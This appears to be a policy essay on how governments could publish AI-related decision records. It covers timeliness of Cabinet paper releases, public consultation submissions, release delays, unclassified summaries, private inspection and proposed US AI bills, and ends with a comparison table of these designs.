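The Public Service Commission's *Proactive release of Cabinet papers July to December 2023* reported that 69 per cent of released papers, 177 out of 257, came out within 30 working days. That percentage leaves out papers that ministers had approved for release but departments had not yet published. The Commission's table lists about 400 approved papers, so about 44 per cent of approved papers came out within the 30 days. Some of the unpublished papers were not yet due when the period ended, and a change of government late in the year probably delayed others.

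Timeliness varied widely between portfolios. All 22 foreign affairs papers came out on time, but only four of the 18 defence papers and four of the 34 environment papers did. Neither of the two papers on national security and intelligence had come out by the end of the year. The two AI papers were easy to release because they contained no test results or intelligence. A paper on how officials review unreleased models would probably face the same delays as the defence papers.

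Even published papers can be hard to find. In *System for recording Cabinet and Cabinet Committee papers* (2025), a letter to New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, the McGuinness Institute, a think tank, counted 563 papers published in the year to June 2024 and 361 that ministers had approved but departments had not published. It proposed a single central register, saying that papers often carry no date, that similar titles are easy to confuse, and that it is not always clear which department holds a paper. In *Science, Innovation and Technology Reforms*, an exchange on a public website for access requests, a requester had found the minute of a June 2025 decision on MBIE's site but got the Cabinet paper behind it only by asking.

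The Institute had also asked why approved papers did not appear. In the Public Service Commission's *Official Information Request* (2025), officials replied that there were many possible reasons and that the responsible minister ultimately decides. The rule is an instruction from Cabinet, so an outsider who wants to challenge a paper's absence has to make an ordinary access request, then complain to the Ombudsman if the department refuses.

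The Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Proactive release of Cabinet Material* (2024) sets the same 30-business-day limit for documents that the state's Cabinet has considered since 25 March 2024. Queensland therefore publishes the kind of paper that Australia's federal access law lets the national government withhold without weighing the public interest. The Welsh Government's *Cabinet meeting* (2025) shows that the minutes of ministers' 16 June 2025 meeting came out nine weeks later. New Zealand and Queensland both tell officials that the prospect of release must not weaken their advice. That instruction may help, but nobody can tell from a published paper what its author left out.

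### Publishing what outsiders told the government

Governments can publish what companies, experts and campaigners told them without exposing any official's advice. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and in April it announced that it had published more than 10,000 comments (White House, 2025). NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses and says that staff worked to remove proprietary material. The comments came out about three months before the plan, so readers could later check whether each company got what it had asked for.

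Canada published expert advice as well. Its innovation department, ISED, ran a 30-day consultation in October 2025 and appointed an AI Strategy Task Force of 28 people, who wrote 32 reports. In February 2026 it released all the reports with a summary of both exercises. Officials had used four AI models to sort 64,600 answers from the public and to analyse the expert reports.

The original reports let outsiders check the government's summary. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), a commentary by a Canadian law professor, compared the two and found that the summary consistently softened the reports. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. The summary presented trust in AI as an agreed goal and left out most of that dispute.

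Geist used two chatbots to summarise the reports, so his comparison could contain errors. But BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* reviewed nearly 350 pages of recommendations and also called the result "fractured". BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* criticised the department for not explaining how human reviewers checked the AI output. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, pointed out that the department had also published the raw survey data, and that critics could respond at once without a long access request. She wants this to become standard practice.

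Published inputs do not show how officials weighed them. Suppose ten of 28 experts want compulsory audits of powerful models, eight want voluntary audits and ten do not mention the subject. If the government chooses voluntary audits, officials may have found the eight more persuasive or estimated that compulsory audits would cost too much, or the minister may have decided before the experts were appointed. The 32 reports would be the same in each case.

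The Canadian government told a parliamentary committee, in evidence published by the House of Commons, that its national AI strategy was "shaped by real input". It then claimed in the strategy itself, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026), that its pragmatic approach was exactly what Canadians had asked for. Readers can check whether some Canadians asked for it, but they can't see why the government preferred those views to others.

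Consultations also miss private lobbying. A developer might file a public comment supporting safety tests but tell officials in a meeting that the tests would drive it abroad. It would help if governments published notes of such meetings, and also published whether they had accepted each main recommendation and why. American agencies already have to answer significant comments when they make binding regulations, but usually not when they write a national plan or a voluntary framework.

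### Choosing a delay

Delayed release lets officials speak freely while a decision is open and lets the public hold them to account afterwards. The Federal Reserve waits five years before publishing transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, but newcomers still spoke more cautiously despite the delay. Governments can hold intelligence records much longer. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, told a House of Commons committee that it would send its historical intelligence records from before 1975 to the national archives by the end of 2026.

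A five-year delay is too long for much of AI policy. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, and government testers make the same mistake in every review. If the government publishes each assessment six weeks after its decision, outsiders can point out the mistake before the second review. The testers will have misjudged four models before outsiders can read the first assessment if the delay is one year, and 20 if it is five.

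Rapid change also shortens the time some records need to stay secret. Commercial details, for example, matter less once a developer has moved on to a newer model. Other dangers of disclosure last much longer, because people can keep using a model they have downloaded.

Different records suit different delays. A government could publish the rules of a review scheme when it adopts them, because companies are already following them. It could publish test results and the risk assessment about six weeks after deciding on a model, holding back only passages that would still help an attacker. It could keep briefs on options and recommendations private for a year or two, so that an analyst is less likely to face headlines about her advice while she is still working on the policy. It could hold papers that reveal disagreements between ministers until after an election, or longer if those ministers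 are still in office.

Officials will sometimes need to extend a delay, but they should have to name the remaining danger in writing and renew the claim every few months, and an independent body should be able to reject it. Otherwise, they could always justify more delay by saying that AI policy is still developing. New Zealand's exception for advice "under active consideration" is open to this problem, because a government rarely finishes its AI policy.

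### Separating facts, writing summaries and using a private reader

Officials can make partial release easier by drafting papers so that sensitive passages are easy to remove, as New Zealand's circular asks. In a paper on an AI model, they could put the test conditions and results in one part, the intelligence in another and the recommendation in a third, then publish the first part without editing the rest. But officials choose what to put in the factual part. They could leave out an awkward test, or present a doubtful estimate as advice so that it stays closed.

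When facts are dangerous to release, a government can publish an unclassified summary, as Britain does with its National Risk Register. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, from June 2026, reported that American officials had directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had tested DeepSeek's models, to stop publishing its reports. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later refused to release the framework for reviewing AI models.

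A summary can also mislead, and readers without the original cannot tell. In American criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors offer an unclassified summary in place of a classified document, but the judge accepts it only if the defendant would have substantially the same ability to make his defence. An AI testing body could ask a specialist with security clearance to apply a similar test and certify that the summary conveys the same level of risk as the full assessment. The specialist would need to be independent of the officials who had approved the model.

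Private inspection lets a judge, commissioner or ombudsman read the whole document and decide how much of it the public can see. In the disputes over the EU's transport opinion and Britain's copyright papers, inspection came late, and only because someone had complained. The requester also has to argue without knowing what the document contains, while the government can explain its view in private to a judge who will often defer to it on security.

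### What the bills before Congress would publish

Bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would make AI developers disclose more. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its tests. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* also lists transparency reports from large developers. The bill grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the news site ArcaMax, that draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to establish public frameworks for their most advanced models.

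All the duties in these accounts fall on companies. A developer's published framework would explain how the company manages risk, but not which tests officials had run or what result would have led them to object. As of early December, the revised FRONTIER Act and two rival proposals, none of them law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That regulator would hold test results and make decisions that outsiders would want to check.

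Unless a bill set its own publication duties, the Freedom of Information Act would determine what the regulator had to disclose. The Act requires agencies to publish regulations that apply generally, and they usually cannot enforce an unpublished one against a company. But they can if the company already knows the terms, so this limit protects companies much better than it protects the public. Officials could privately show a rule to the few developers it covers and then enforce it without publishing it.

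The Act would give the public less access to the results of reviews, since the exemptions for classified material and confidential business information would still apply. A bill could address this by requiring the regulator to publish its criteria, the number of models it had reviewed and a short account of each decision within a fixed time. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced another proposal on 19 November. Legislators could still add such a clause to it, since an outline is easier to amend than a finished bill.

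### The designs compared

The table sets each design against the main objection from each camp.

| Design | Supporters of publication | Defenders of confidential advice | Defenders of secrecy on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet papers within 30 business days | Answers the demand for prompt reasons; leaves rejected options and most briefs closed | Keeps discussion and most briefs private; officials may still soften the paper | Answers the objection, because ministers can withhold dangerous passages |
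| Publishing outsiders' submissions | Shows who asked for what; leaves the weighing hidden | Answers the objection, because no official's advice comes out | Mostly answers it if officials remove sensitive details |
| Fixed delay | Allows later judgement; may come too late to correct a decision | Reduces the pressure on officials without removing it | Works for secrets that expire; fails for lasting dangers |
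| Facts released, opinions withheld | Lets outsiders check the evidence; leaves the choice unexplained | Mostly answers the objection, though the selection of facts may hint at the advice | Leaves the objection standing where the facts are the danger |
| Unclassified summary | Reveals the main risks; readers cannot check the summary alone | Answers the objection if the summary leaves out individual views | Mostly answers it, though an adversary might combine summaries |
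| Private inspection | Can expose a false claim of secrecy; the public still cannot judge the policy | Answers the objection unless the reader orders release | Answers it if the reader has clearance and can judge the danger |
| Publication duties on developers | Reveals companies' methods; leaves the government's criteria and results closed | Answers the objection, because officials' advice is not involved | Depends on whether developers can remove details useful to attackers |
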